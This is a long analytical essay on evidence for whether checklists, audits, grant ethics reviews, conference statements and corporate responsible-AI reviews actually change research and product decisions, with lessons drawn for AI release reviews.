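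Looking only at operations in which staff completed the checklist properly does not solve the problem, because staff are more likely to skip the checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger. Van Klei and colleagues did this in a Dutch hospital and found that the odds of death after full completion were less than half of what they had been before the checklist (odds ratio 0.44, 0.28 to 0.70), while partial completion brought no benefit.

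A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a hospital treats 900 routine patients, of whom 1% die, and 100 emergency patients, of whom 10% die. The overall death rate is 1.9%. The hospital then introduces a checklist that has no effect. Staff complete it for 800 of the routine patients and 20 of the emergency patients. Ten of those 820 patients die, a rate of 1.2%. Compared with the old rate, the checklist appears to have prevented more than a third of deaths.

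Poor use is a credible explanation for the Ontario result, but nobody filmed Ontario's operating rooms, so it remains a guess. If every failure were blamed on poor implementation, no result could count against the checklist. The Norwegian trial is better evidence that a checklist can reduce harm. Its staff reported using all three parts in 73% of operations, which may be an overestimate, and complications still fell. They received standard lectures and training materials, and did not know which outcomes the researchers were measuring.

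### Asking authors and developers to do better

Surgical teams that use the checklist as intended have to stop and talk. Many reviews of research and software require less. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested one such requirement in a large trial at the journal *PLOS ONE*, using papers about animal experiments. The ARRIVE guidelines list what such a paper should report, including how the researchers chose the number of animals and whether they assigned them to groups at random.

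The journal randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts into two groups and asked for a completed ARRIVE checklist in one of them. Assessors who did not know each paper's group then judged the published articles. No article in either group met the guidelines in full. Reporting was clearly better on only one item, how the animals were kept, which 74% of papers in the checklist group described, compared with 52% in the other group.

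The trial shows that asking for a form can have almost no effect on the work the form describes. But authors received the request when they submitted their papers, after the experiments were finished, so a question about random assignment could only prompt them to report what they had done. A funder that asked the same question before the experiment might get a different result.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes an experiment in which 63 students and 105 professional developers made ethical choices in 11 short scenarios. Some participants also saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. Their choices did not differ significantly from those of participants who had not seen it.

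This is good evidence that reading a document once has little effect, but weaker evidence about codes in general. The participants made hypothetical choices, with no manager pressing them to launch and no colleague who could cite the code against them. The earlier argument that written rules help internal critics depends on both being present.

Documentation about a particular dataset seems more useful than general principles. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it for a machine-learning task. Eleven also received a datasheet, a document explaining where a dataset came from and what it contains. Those with the datasheet raised ethical problems earlier and more often than those without it.

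A sample of 23 is too small for a precise estimate, and discussing a problem in an exercise is very different from refusing to use the data at work. The datasheet's effect was therefore at the second of the six levels, where somebody notices a risk. It may have worked better than the code of ethics because it gave people facts about the data they were given, so they had less to work out themselves.

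In a more recent experiment, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, for feedback from a language model. The model sent reviewers private suggestions, for example when a criticism was too vague to act on. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and researchers who did not know which version was which rated the revised ones as more informative. Clearer reviews may help authors improve their papers, but the experiment does not show that the conference made better decisions about what to accept. The reviewers were also judging scientific quality rather than danger.

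### Auditors whom the factories did not choose

Unlike these interventions, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed what people stood to gain or lose by being honest. Large polluting factories there had to commission a yearly emissions audit from a private firm that they chose and paid themselves, so an auditor who reported the truth risked losing the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial in 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes together:

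- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Auditors' reports under the old system were largely false. For one common pollutant, particulates from factory chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just under the limit. The reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

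The factories then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest fall relative to the differences between factories. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. This is rare experimental evidence that better auditing can change what the audited company does. Duflo and colleagues raised the chance of getting caught, p in the earlier calculation, by making breaches harder to hide. They did not replace the factories' managers or tighten the legal limits.

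The trial supports the prediction that independent reviewers report more failures, with two qualifications. First, the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is unclear from the results how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or rechecks. Second, the new auditors were backed by a regulator that could fine a factory or shut it down. Where nobody can act on a bad report, more honest auditors might make reports more accurate without reducing pollution.

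### What carries over to AI

A surgical checklist confirms that people have taken steps already known to help. Everyone agrees that the surgeon should operate on the correct knee, and the team can check which one it is by looking at the mark on the patient's skin. Parts of a release review are similar: staff can confirm that the model they are about to release is the version they tested, that the monitoring system is on, and that outside testers had the access they were promised. A short list, read aloud by the people responsible, could catch such mistakes, and the Norwegian trial gives some reason to expect that it would.

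But no list of known steps answers the central question in a release review, such as whether Astra had Critical cyber ability. A team could complete every item and still be wrong. A developer also has much less opportunity than a hospital to find out which items on its list are useful, because it cannot observe the attacks that its safeguards prevent.

Developers and surgeons also have different motives. A surgeon may resent a two-minute delay but gains nothing from operating on the wrong knee, whereas a developer can profit from an early release. If nurses falsely tick boxes to avoid an awkward question from a manager, staff with a launch date to meet have at least as much reason to do so. AI companies therefore probably have a gap between recorded and observed completion too, although the Copenhagen percentages can't be used to estimate its size. Measuring it would require comparing the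 tests listed in a system card with the logs of the tests that staff ran.

Gujarat's factories are closer to AI developers in this respect, because they profited from the harm that the auditors were looking for. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluators creates the same conflict of interest, and lawmakers who write audit duties for AI developers could remove it in the same way. Rechecking an AI evaluation would be harder than rechecking a factory audit, where an engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against a fixed limit. If a second team of evaluators gets a dangerous answer from a model that the first team passed, the first team may have lied, or the second may have found a better way to ask.

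## Ethics reviews of research grants and conference papers

Unlike the checklist in the *PLOS ONE* trial, a grant review takes place before the research begins, and the funder can withhold money. Conference reviewers assess finished work and can do no more than refuse to publish it. If early timing and the power to refuse matter as much as they should in theory, grant reviews should change more research than conference checklists do.

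### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American universities have long had institutional review boards to protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A team that trains a surveillance model on public data may fall outside the board's remit because it does not experiment on people.

In 2020 a group at Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to consider harms to society. It first reviewed grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In their paper *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) described how the review works and evaluated its first year.

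Applicants submit a statement, usually about a page long, with their proposal. In the first part they describe the risks to society, to groups within it, and to other parts of the world. In the second they set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows those principles. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

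HAI judges scientific merit first and sends the ethics panel only the proposals it wants to fund. Two faculty members read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different discipline. They write comments for the applicants and score their concern from 1 to 5, but the applicants don't see the score. The full panel then discusses the proposals that worry its members most. It clears some immediately and asks the other teams to reply.

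Those teams answer in writing and can commit to particular safeguards. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange takes one to two weeks. When the panel is satisfied, it sends its recommendation to HAI, which releases the money.

The panel can recommend against funding, but its chairs treat this as a last resort, and HAI kept the final decision. The Stanford Daily reported that the review is not meant to determine whether a proposal gets funded. In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021), Margaret Levi, one of the founders, said that decisions were ultimately up to the individual researcher. The panel's main leverage is that a team has to wait for its money if it ignores the panel's questions.

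### A model that predicts toxicity

One team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While writing the statement, the researchers looked at the example risks in the instructions and realised that someone could use their tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and to monitor how people used it.

The panel thought the tool would attract malicious users and encouraged the researchers to do more. They consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then voluntarily returned to the panel for advice, and the ESR began developing a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI (2024) gave this account in a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US funder of basic research.

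This case closely resembles the invented antibiotic grant. It reached at least the second and third of the six levels, because the team noticed a risk and changed its plan. Writing the statement led the team to notice the risk before any panellist had read it. But the letter does not describe the finished tool, how the team monitored its users, or whether anyone tried to misuse it. The organisers also chose the example, presumably because it went well.

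### What changed in the first year

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a reply from all six large teams and ten of the seed teams, or 39% of all teams. Three seed teams went through more than one round. At least one panellist wanted to veto several projects, but the panel eventually supported all 41 and HAI funded them.

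Because no grants were refused, any effect of the review would have to appear in the research plans. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed grants after the review, and researchers from 23 projects replied. Of those who answered, 58% said the process had influenced their design (95% interval 37% to 77%). Among those whom the panel had asked to respond during the review, 67% said so. All respondents were willing to go through the review again.

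"Influenced the design" could mean anything from a new research question to an extra paragraph. In interviews, 16 researchers from 15 of the projects gave more specific answers.

| What the researcher said about the project's design | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Named a concrete change | 4 |
| Could not name one yet, but expected the review to influence the work | 6 |
| Did not think the review had changed it | 5 |
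| Might have changed it, but had already collected the data | 1 |

Two of the four concrete changes were substantial. One engineering researcher studying buildings that respond to their occupants' well-being said the team might make privacy its main research question. The others changed how they worked with local experts and how they handled privacy and possible misuse. Timing matters even in a review designed to come early, since one researcher had already collected the data.

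The panel was better at finding risks than at suggesting what to do about them. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, it raised at least one risk missing from the team's statement, but it offered specific ways to reduce a risk in only six. Several researchers said they wanted more help judging how serious each problem was. One complained that the comments were a string of "have you thought of" questions about things the team had mostly considered.

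Another researcher, whose team had gone through two rounds of replies, said the second felt like "busy work" because the questions were never going to change the design. Researchers can therefore answer some questions only to complete a review, even when other participants found that review useful.

Some of the effect came before the panel met. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology, because nobody wanted the panel to catch them missing an obvious harm. Like the ten launch teams, this team acted in anticipation of a review, though it feared embarrassment rather than refusal.

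### How far to trust the Stanford results

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledged that they had no record of what participants thought or did before the review. They also had no comparison group, so they could not tell how many teams would have made the same changes anyway. A project led by Sarah Billington, on buildings that sense their occupants' well-being, illustrates the problem. The panel worried that employers could use the sensors to watch their staff, and the team began to consider new ways to aggregate and anonymise the data. But Billington told Stanford HAI that the team was already discussing privacy and that the review had deepened those conversations.

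The people who answered may also have been unusually sympathetic to the ethics review, since a few said they had applied to HAI partly because of it. Twelve of the 35 projects did not answer the survey. The 58% figure represents about 13 of the 23 that did, so the share for all 35 could be as low as 37% if none of the other teams changed anything, or as high as 71% if they all did. The survey also omitted the six large grants, although the panel had questioned every one of them.

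The designers of the review evaluated their own programme. They took some precautions, such as using interviewers from outside the ESR and HAI faculty. A co-author who, as a dean, had authority over some of the participants did not analyse the data. Even so, researchers who hope for another HAI grant have little reason to criticise HAI's ethics process.

The commitments are easier to test than the survey answers. A team building AI tutors promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present and to check that they worked for different groups of students. Another team, developing sensors for stress at work, promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper from the project, which anyone could check by reading the papers. A third team promised to use its satellite-image models only for sustainability. The panel pointed out that the team was relying on malicious users to prefer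 other data, but cleared the project without asking for a reply.

Nobody has published a count of how many such promises researchers kept. In 2021 the organisers were still arranging for HAI to ask about them in grant holders' annual reports. Without that check, a team could satisfy the panel and later drop the safeguard it had promised.

By November 2024 the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, for grants worth more than $67 million. Panels or applicants had identified bias as a risk in 80% of the HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These figures don't measure how much of the research changed, and the letter gives no figure for how much of the grant money teams spent differently.

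Stanford now handles enough proposals for a better test. HAI could set aside the riskiest ones, randomly excuse half of the remaining applicants from the review, and ask outside assessors to compare each team's original plan with what it did a year later. By a rough calculation, an experiment with 160 proposals would usually detect a difference of about 22 percentage points in the share of teams that changed their design, but it could miss a smaller effect.

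### The European record

The European Union reviews the ethics of far more proposals. In *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021) studied 8,482 proposals that two large programmes had selected for funding between 2016 and 2019. The European Research Council (ERC) funds research led by individual scientists, and the other programme funds fellowships and doctoral training. Both were part of Horizon 2020, which Horizon Europe has since replaced.

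Applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues, such as experiments on animals or the use of personal data. Independent experts then screened the proposals that scientific reviewers had ranked highly enough to fund. They could clear a proposal, clear it with conditions, or send it for a deeper assessment. In very rare cases, the Commission could reject a proposal on ethical grounds.

The experts attached conditions to 4,936 of the 8,482 proposals, or 58%. In those 4,936, the applicants had listed about 8,000 ethical issues and the experts found about 18,300. The gap suggests that self-assessment misses many issues, but it would be smaller across all the proposals, because Buljan and colleagues examined only those with conditions, where the experts were most likely to have found something missing.

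The experts wrote about 31,700 requirements for these proposals, more than six for each. A requirement could be as minor as updating the ethics section of the project description, but for 9% of the proposals, researchers had to appoint an independent ethics adviser. The records show what the experts asked for, but not whether the researchers would have done it anyway or whether participants were safer as a result.

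The two programmes also differed in when researchers had to comply. ERC grant holders had to meet about three-quarters of their requirements before signing the grant agreement. In the fellowship and training programme, more than 99% of requirements were due after signing. If a funder has less leverage once it has committed the money, the ERC's conditions should be harder to ignore, although Buljan and colleagues did not measure compliance.

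| Review | Proposals | Asked to reply or given conditions | Refused on ethical grounds | Evidence that research changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford ESR, first year | 41 | 16 (39%) | 0 | 58% of survey respondents reported an influence; 4 of 16 interviewees named a change |
| Horizon 2020, two programmes, 2016–2019 | 8,482 | 4,936 (58%) | Very rare; no count | About 31,700 requirements; no measure of what researchers did |

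The percentages in the third column can't be used to rank the reviews by strictness. The Stanford panel asked about harm to society, while the European experts mostly dealt with research participants, personal data, animals, safety and work outside the EU. The European figures also omit fellowship and training proposals that went to the Commission for a deeper assessment, including those involving human embryos. If the Commission refused any proposals, they were probably among these.

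Both reviews came after the scientific judges had chosen the winning proposals. This order spares ethics experts from reading proposals that will fail anyway, but it may be one reason both reviews relied on conditions.

### What happened at the National Science Foundation

Congress tried to make questions about social harm part of ordinary grant applications. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act (now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code) required NSF to revise its instructions to applicants within 24 months of 9 August 2022. Proposals would have to cover ethical and societal considerations where these applied, and NSF would evaluate those considerations before making an award.

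The law allows applicants to treat the requirement as a formality. An applicant may simply state that no risks are readily foreseeable, and the considerations count towards a funding decision only as NSF's director deems necessary. Still, the requirement would have been new. NSF already judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts", but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) pointed out that funders tend to word such criteria in terms of public benefit. Applicants therefore have little incentive to mention possible harm.

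The deadline passed on 9 August 2024. Eighteen days later, NSF's *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) invited the public to suggest how to carry out the law. NSF later extended the closing date from 15 November to 13 December.

The replies disagreed about who should judge the risks. The Stanford group wanted NSF to add questions about harm to its existing merit review, with one or two extra panellists where a project needed them, because a separate process would take more time. Stanford's own review is separate from HAI's merit review, so the group was recommending a less time-consuming process than the one it had built. FASEB, a federation of American biological societies, wanted a separate process. It argued that merit reviewers, whom NSF picks for their knowledge of a scientific field, may not be able to assess ethical or security risks.

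On 12 December, a day before the consultation closed, NSF (2024) released a draft of its next proposal guide for comment, so the draft cannot have reflected all the replies. NSF never issued a final version. A year later, NSF's *Policy Notice* (2025) deferred the new guide because an executive order had required the White House budget office to rewrite the rules for all federal grants.

The notice made 16 interim changes to the old guide. Several implemented sections of the CHIPS and Science Act, including those on Confucius Institutes, foreign funding and research-security training, but none implemented section 10343. The delay to the full guide therefore does not explain the omission, since NSF implemented other parts of the act through interim changes.

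In June 2026 NSF released another draft, now called the Guidance on Financial Assistance. It could in principle include the ethics requirement, because NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) listed changes required by statute among its purposes. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026), a selective summary of the most relevant changes for FASEB's members, did not mention the requirement. Comments closed on 24 August (Neely, 2026, *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*). NSF (2026) planned a further 30-day comment period and hoped to issue the guidance in the early to middle part of the fiscal year that began in October.

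Two years after the legal deadline, the consultation had not led to a new requirement in the guide that applicants follow. Congress made a policy that an agency failed to carry out, which is an example of policy–practice decoupling. The failure may not have been deliberate, because the government's grant rules were changing at the same time.

### Risky biology and the power to stop a grant

The same draft would change how NSF classifies dangerous biological research, replacing "dual use research of concern" (work that others could readily turn to harm) with "dangerous gain of function". Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily between people. The change follows an executive order on the safety of biological research.

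Changing the definition would also make the record of reviews harder to interpret. If NSF then referred fewer projects for review, researchers might be proposing fewer dangerous projects, or the new definition might cover fewer of them. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to reclassify a sample of old proposals under the new definition.

Cobb also reported that senior leaders would review funding recommendations, and that NSF would gain wider powers to cut, suspend or end grants, including when its priorities changed. NSF would then have much more power than Stanford's panel has. But a cancelled grant is evidence of an effective safety review only if the funder cancelled it because of a risk. An agency, or a private funder of AI safety research, could show whether that was the reason by publishing the original plan, the risk its reviewers found, the condition they set and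 how the team responded.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, similarly required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical issues and possible consequences for society. Bernstein and colleagues called such requirements worthwhile but objected that conferences enforce them only at the end of the research, after researchers have chosen their data, models and evaluation methods.

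*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of the 2020 statements. Their subjects included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. The statements differed in how specific they were, how certain their authors sounded, and whether they emphasised good or bad consequences. Some also recommended ways to prevent harm.

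This kind of study can show whether authors engaged with the question, but not whether they learned anything from it. A team that writes a thoughtful paragraph may have worried about misuse for years. A vague paragraph doesn't prove that the exercise was useless either, because the authors may have discussed the question frankly and published only the safest part of what they said.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year and introduced a checklist in 2021. The checklist covers more subjects than the statement did, including a paper's limitations, its code and data, and its possible negative effects on society. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and can justify a "no". *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) gathered the 2020 statements into a dataset so that other researchers could learn from them.

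The change made completion easier to check and probably reduced the work for authors whose papers had no obvious social consequences, but it also made answering without thinking easier. The Stanford organisers faced the same trade-off when their applicants asked for more specific questions, while one warned that too much structure would make the statements "template-y".

### How a conference can act on an ethical problem

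A statement or checklist changes a decision only if somebody can act on the answers. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) described several ways for conferences to do this. Ordinary reviewers can consider ethics themselves, but they may lack the expertise or the time. They can also flag worrying papers for a separate committee with experts in fields such as privacy, security and philosophy. The committee can review these papers after the scientific review, and the conference can accept a flagged paper on condition that its authors fix the problem.

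Having the ethics committee review only the papers that ordinary reviewers flag saves the experts' time, but they never see the papers those reviewers fail to flag. It also makes the committee's effect harder to measure, because most rejected conference papers are rejected for reasons other than ethics.

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers and accepts a quarter of them on scientific grounds. A hundred of the papers have serious ethical problems, and reviewers flag 60 of those. If the hundred papers are of average scientific quality, reviewers reject 45 of the 60 on scientific grounds anyway, so the ethics committee can change the outcome for only the other 15. The conference also accepts ten of the 40 unflagged papers without any ethics review.

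If the committee rejected all 15 papers, the ethics review would have changed only a quarter of the decisions on the 60 flagged papers, even though the conference could truthfully report that it published none of them.

Even rejecting a paper has limited effect. Machine-learning researchers often post their papers online before a conference decides on them, and they can submit rejected work elsewhere. They have usually built the model by the time a conference reviews the paper, whereas a funder that turns down a project may prevent it, at least until the team finds other money.

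### Checklists for reproducible research

Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, introduced a checklist in 2020 to make results easier to reproduce. It reminds authors to report details such as the settings used to train a model. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to the checklist in *Reproducibility in NLP*.

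Authors reported more about their models' efficiency, training settings and validation results after the checklist was introduced. This result is more encouraging than that of the *PLOS ONE* trial, but the evidence is weaker, because reporting standards in the field might have been rising anyway. NLP authors can also fix some omissions at the last minute, for example by looking up a training setting they forgot to mention.

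Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Reviewers may have rewarded good reporting, or careful teams may have written better papers. If authors come to believe that "yes" answers improve their chances, they will have a reason to answer "yes" even when it is untrue.

Even with the checklist, only 46% of submissions claimed to release their code. Reviewers rated those papers 8% higher for reproducibility than the rest, a bigger difference than for any other checklist item. Papers that collected new data were 5% less likely to be accepted. These findings show that a conference checklist can be associated with better disclosure when authors already have the missing information, but they don't measure harm.

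### An AI assistant for the NeurIPS checklist

In 2024 NeurIPS tried using a language model to check authors' checklist answers before they submitted their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which authors volunteered 234 papers. The model compared each paper with its checklist answers and suggested improvements.

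More than 70% of the authors who answered a survey afterwards found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. Some authors submitted a second version to the assistant, so Goldberg and colleagues could see actual revisions as well as intentions. Several had made substantial changes in response to particular comments. This is better evidence than a survey alone, but the authors had chosen to take part, and no randomly selected group went without the assistant.

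Of 52 complaints from authors, 20 were about inaccurate feedback and 14 about excessive strictness. In a separate test, the researchers got better scores by giving the assistant made-up justifications for their checklist answers. An author could therefore use the assistant to write a more convincing form without improving the paper. To catch this, a reviewer would have to check the claims against the work itself, for example by trying to run the code that the authors say they have released.

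## What staff and company records say about internal reviews

Research funders and conferences have let researchers count the conditions set and the revisions authors made. Companies rarely publish the plan a team brought to an internal review, so outsiders depend on interviews with staff and whatever companies report. The interviews help explain why product teams ignore reviewers, while the company reports give more detail about what teams changed.

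### Reviewers without authority

Many AI ethics workers have to persuade product teams because they cannot overrule them. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of these workers, found that technology companies' ethics policies were disconnected from their practices and results. The companies prioritized products and product metrics. Ethics workers had little formal authority, so they relied on personal influence and campaigned for changes without much support.

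A reviewer might want two more weeks to test whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly. She can't stop the launch herself, so she has to convince a product manager whose performance rating depends on the launch. If she succeeds, she uses up goodwill she will need for the next product, and she may start objecting only in the worst cases. If the company moves her to another department, her successor has to build new relationships, because her influence came from those rather than from a rule.

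The study found that ethics workers often faced high personal risk, which could be especially severe for people from marginalised backgrounds. Some of these workers may be well placed to notice when a product fails their own community, so a company that makes it dangerous for them to object can lose useful warnings.

Fear also makes review records harder to interpret. If a file contains no objections, an auditor who reads only that file cannot tell whether the product was safe or a reviewer saw a problem and kept quiet.

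Later evidence suggests this fear persists. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an investigation for the American broadcaster NPR, quoted two former Meta employees who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes changes to the company's whistleblower policy, made partly to cover concerns about AI, but how well such a policy protects reviewers depends on how the company treats those who use it.

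### Late reviews and launch targets

Reviews can start late because they take time to prepare. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, wrote that experts at Meta often spent hours gathering information and completing standard forms before a review could begin. Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, was promoting the automated system that replaced much of this work. Slow preparation still matters if early reviews produce more changes, as predicted earlier.

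An early warning may still have little effect on a team with a launch target. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have no incentive to prioritize privacy. Allyn and Bond also reported that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

A manager who delays a feature to protect users therefore hurts her own performance rating, while the benefit goes to other people. A penalty large enough to worry the company may not worry her if she expects to change jobs before anyone discovers the problem.

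### What a checklist can give an objector

Written rules such as a compulsory checklist can help internal critics. The reviewer in the hiring example could ask for the age comparison that the checklist requires without accusing her colleagues of carelessness.

In 2020, Michael Madaio and three co-authors at Microsoft Research studied what practitioners wanted from an AI fairness checklist. They conducted semi-structured interviews, then designed a checklist with practitioners over several rounds. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the researchers asked how practitioners already found and reduced unfairness, what they hoped and feared checklists would do, and how their organisations might use one.

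This method can produce a checklist that suits the people who have to complete it, but asking them how they imagine using it cannot show whether it changes launch decisions. Madaio and his colleagues also recognised that a procedure alone cannot settle conflicts between values. For example, a bank may find that equalising approval rates between two groups makes its loan model less accurate for one of them. A checklist can require the bank to measure both approval rates and accuracy, but someone still has to decide which to prioritise.

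A completed checklist can also help a manager dismiss an objection, because the manager can point out that the team has done everything on it. Krieger said some self-assessments at Meta had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A checklist therefore helps an objector most when it lists the missing work and someone outside the product team decides whether an answer is good enough.

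For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed industry practitioners, mainly about large companies that develop or use AI. They mapped the organisational structures that helped or hindered responsible-AI work, the structures practitioners would prefer, and the steps needed to get there. Their approach treats a company's culture and structure as part of why its ethics work succeeds or fails. If so, the same checklist could work well in one company and become a formality in another.

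The studies by Madaio and colleagues and by Rakova and colleagues predate the first frontier safety frameworks, and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* appeared the year developers began publishing them. All three studies dealt with fairness or AI ethics rather than tests for dangerous abilities. A reviewer who finds that a model can help someone build a weapon may be heard sooner than one who finds that it treats customers unequally, so the older interviews are only partial evidence about today's release gates.

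### Who agrees to an interview

Interviews can uncover a reason for failure that no official document mentions, but they are a poor way to measure how often reviews fail. People with a complaint may be more willing to talk than people whose advice the company followed, which would make failures look more common than they are. Staff who fear for their jobs may refuse to talk, which would have the opposite effect.

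Interviews can misrepresent how often managers ignore warnings, because some reviewers are more willing to talk than others. Suppose that 200 people review products at several companies, and that managers have ignored a serious warning from 40 of them. If half of those 40 agree to an interview, but only 10% of the other 160 do, researchers will speak to 20 people whose warnings were ignored and 16 others. Ignored warnings would then be reported by 56% of interviewees, compared with 20% of all reviewers. If fear instead kept most of the 40 away, the interviews could make the problem look rarer than it is.

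The NPR investigation has a similar limitation, because it could not sample Meta's staff at random. It quoted five people who had worked at Meta or Facebook, only one of them a current employee. The internal Meta documents it used are stronger evidence of how the company planned to run its reviews, because they do not depend on anyone's memory or grievances.

### Microsoft's reviews of sensitive uses

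Microsoft publishes more than most companies about one of its internal reviews. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* contains the company's own account of the rules, under which staff must notify its Office of Responsible AI when a project involves a "sensitive use". According to Microsoft, a project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could have one of three effects:

- It could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets healthcare first might.
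- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might.
- It could restrict human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

The words "foreseeable misuse" prevent a team from avoiding review by describing only the use it intends. But the team, or another part of the company, still has to recognise that the project qualifies.

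The reviewers include engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists, and they can consult a wider panel of experts. They advise the product team and help plan tests. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says the process ends in requirements, which often go beyond the company's general rules for AI. The reviewers can therefore ask for more than a completed form.

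The team has received more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026, or about nine a week. More than 30% of the latest cases involved AI agents or similar systems, which carry out tasks with some independence, and nearly 30% were products that Microsoft built for particular customers. In 2024, 77% of cases involved generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

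Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. Staff answer a few factual questions about each product, and software then sends them a list of requirements suited to it. A mistaken or dishonest answer could result in less demanding requirements for a dangerous product, so Microsoft has added quality checks.

### What the sensitive-use reviews changed

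Microsoft has published several accounts of products that went through its sensitive-use review. Four describe a risk and what the product team did about it.

| Product | Risk identified | Safeguard or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Impression, which drafts the conclusions of radiology reports | Conclusions that do not match the radiologist's findings | Off by default; a radiologist must approve the draft |
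| Copilot Voice, a spoken chat service | Imitation of a person's voice | Software blocks voices that differ too much from those on offer |
| Copilot Cowork, an agent that does office tasks | Harmful content, errors, and hidden instructions from attackers | Users must approve actions that send or change content; the agent refuses to assess individual employees |
| Copilot Health, which answers personal health questions | Unreliable sources and missing medical details | The service draws on credible sources and asks follow-up questions; first release to selected US adults |

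The Smart Impression case is the best evidence that the review itself had an effect, because Microsoft states that the product team added the safeguards to meet the sensitive-use reviewers' requirements. Requiring a radiologist to approve drafts could reduce harm by keeping mistakes out of patients' medical records, provided that busy radiologists read what they approve.

It is less clear whether the reviews led to the safeguards in the other three products. The reviewers helped to identify the risks, but the product teams might have chosen the same safeguards anyway. For example, a company selling an agent to large employers has good commercial reasons to stop it sending emails without permission.

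In other pre-release work, Microsoft tested Phi-4 Multimodal, a model that can process speech. The model inferred personal traits, such as a speaker's personality or country of origin, in 27% of test prompts. After the team added a standing instruction not to do this, the figure fell to 0.4%. These before-and-after measurements are clear evidence that the instruction worked in the tests. But Microsoft also released the model openly, so developers who run it themselves can leave the instruction out.

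Safety changes can also make a product worse for some users. Before the release of MAI-Image-1, a model that turns text into pictures, testers found that it could depict children when a user had only implied their presence. The team made the filter more sensitive, knowing that this would also block some harmless pictures. This changed the product and not just its documentation, but it too may have been the team's own choice.

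### The missing count of refusals

Microsoft has also said that it declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's 2023 article *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. These refusals would count as a changed decision, the fifth of the six levels of effect, if the projects would otherwise have gone ahead.

The recent figures on sensitive uses divide the cases by technology and type of customer, but not by outcome. The two 2026 products in the table make up less than 0.5% of that year's submissions, and Microsoft chose which examples to publish. These examples show that a review can accompany substantial safeguards, but not whether reviewers secured similar changes in nearly every case or in very few.

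Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI sets limits in advance on the development or deployment of what it calls "restricted uses". A count of refusals would miss ideas that engineers dropped because of those limits. A better record would show what each team had planned before the review and whether the reviewers cleared the submission unchanged, narrowed its use, delayed it or stopped it.

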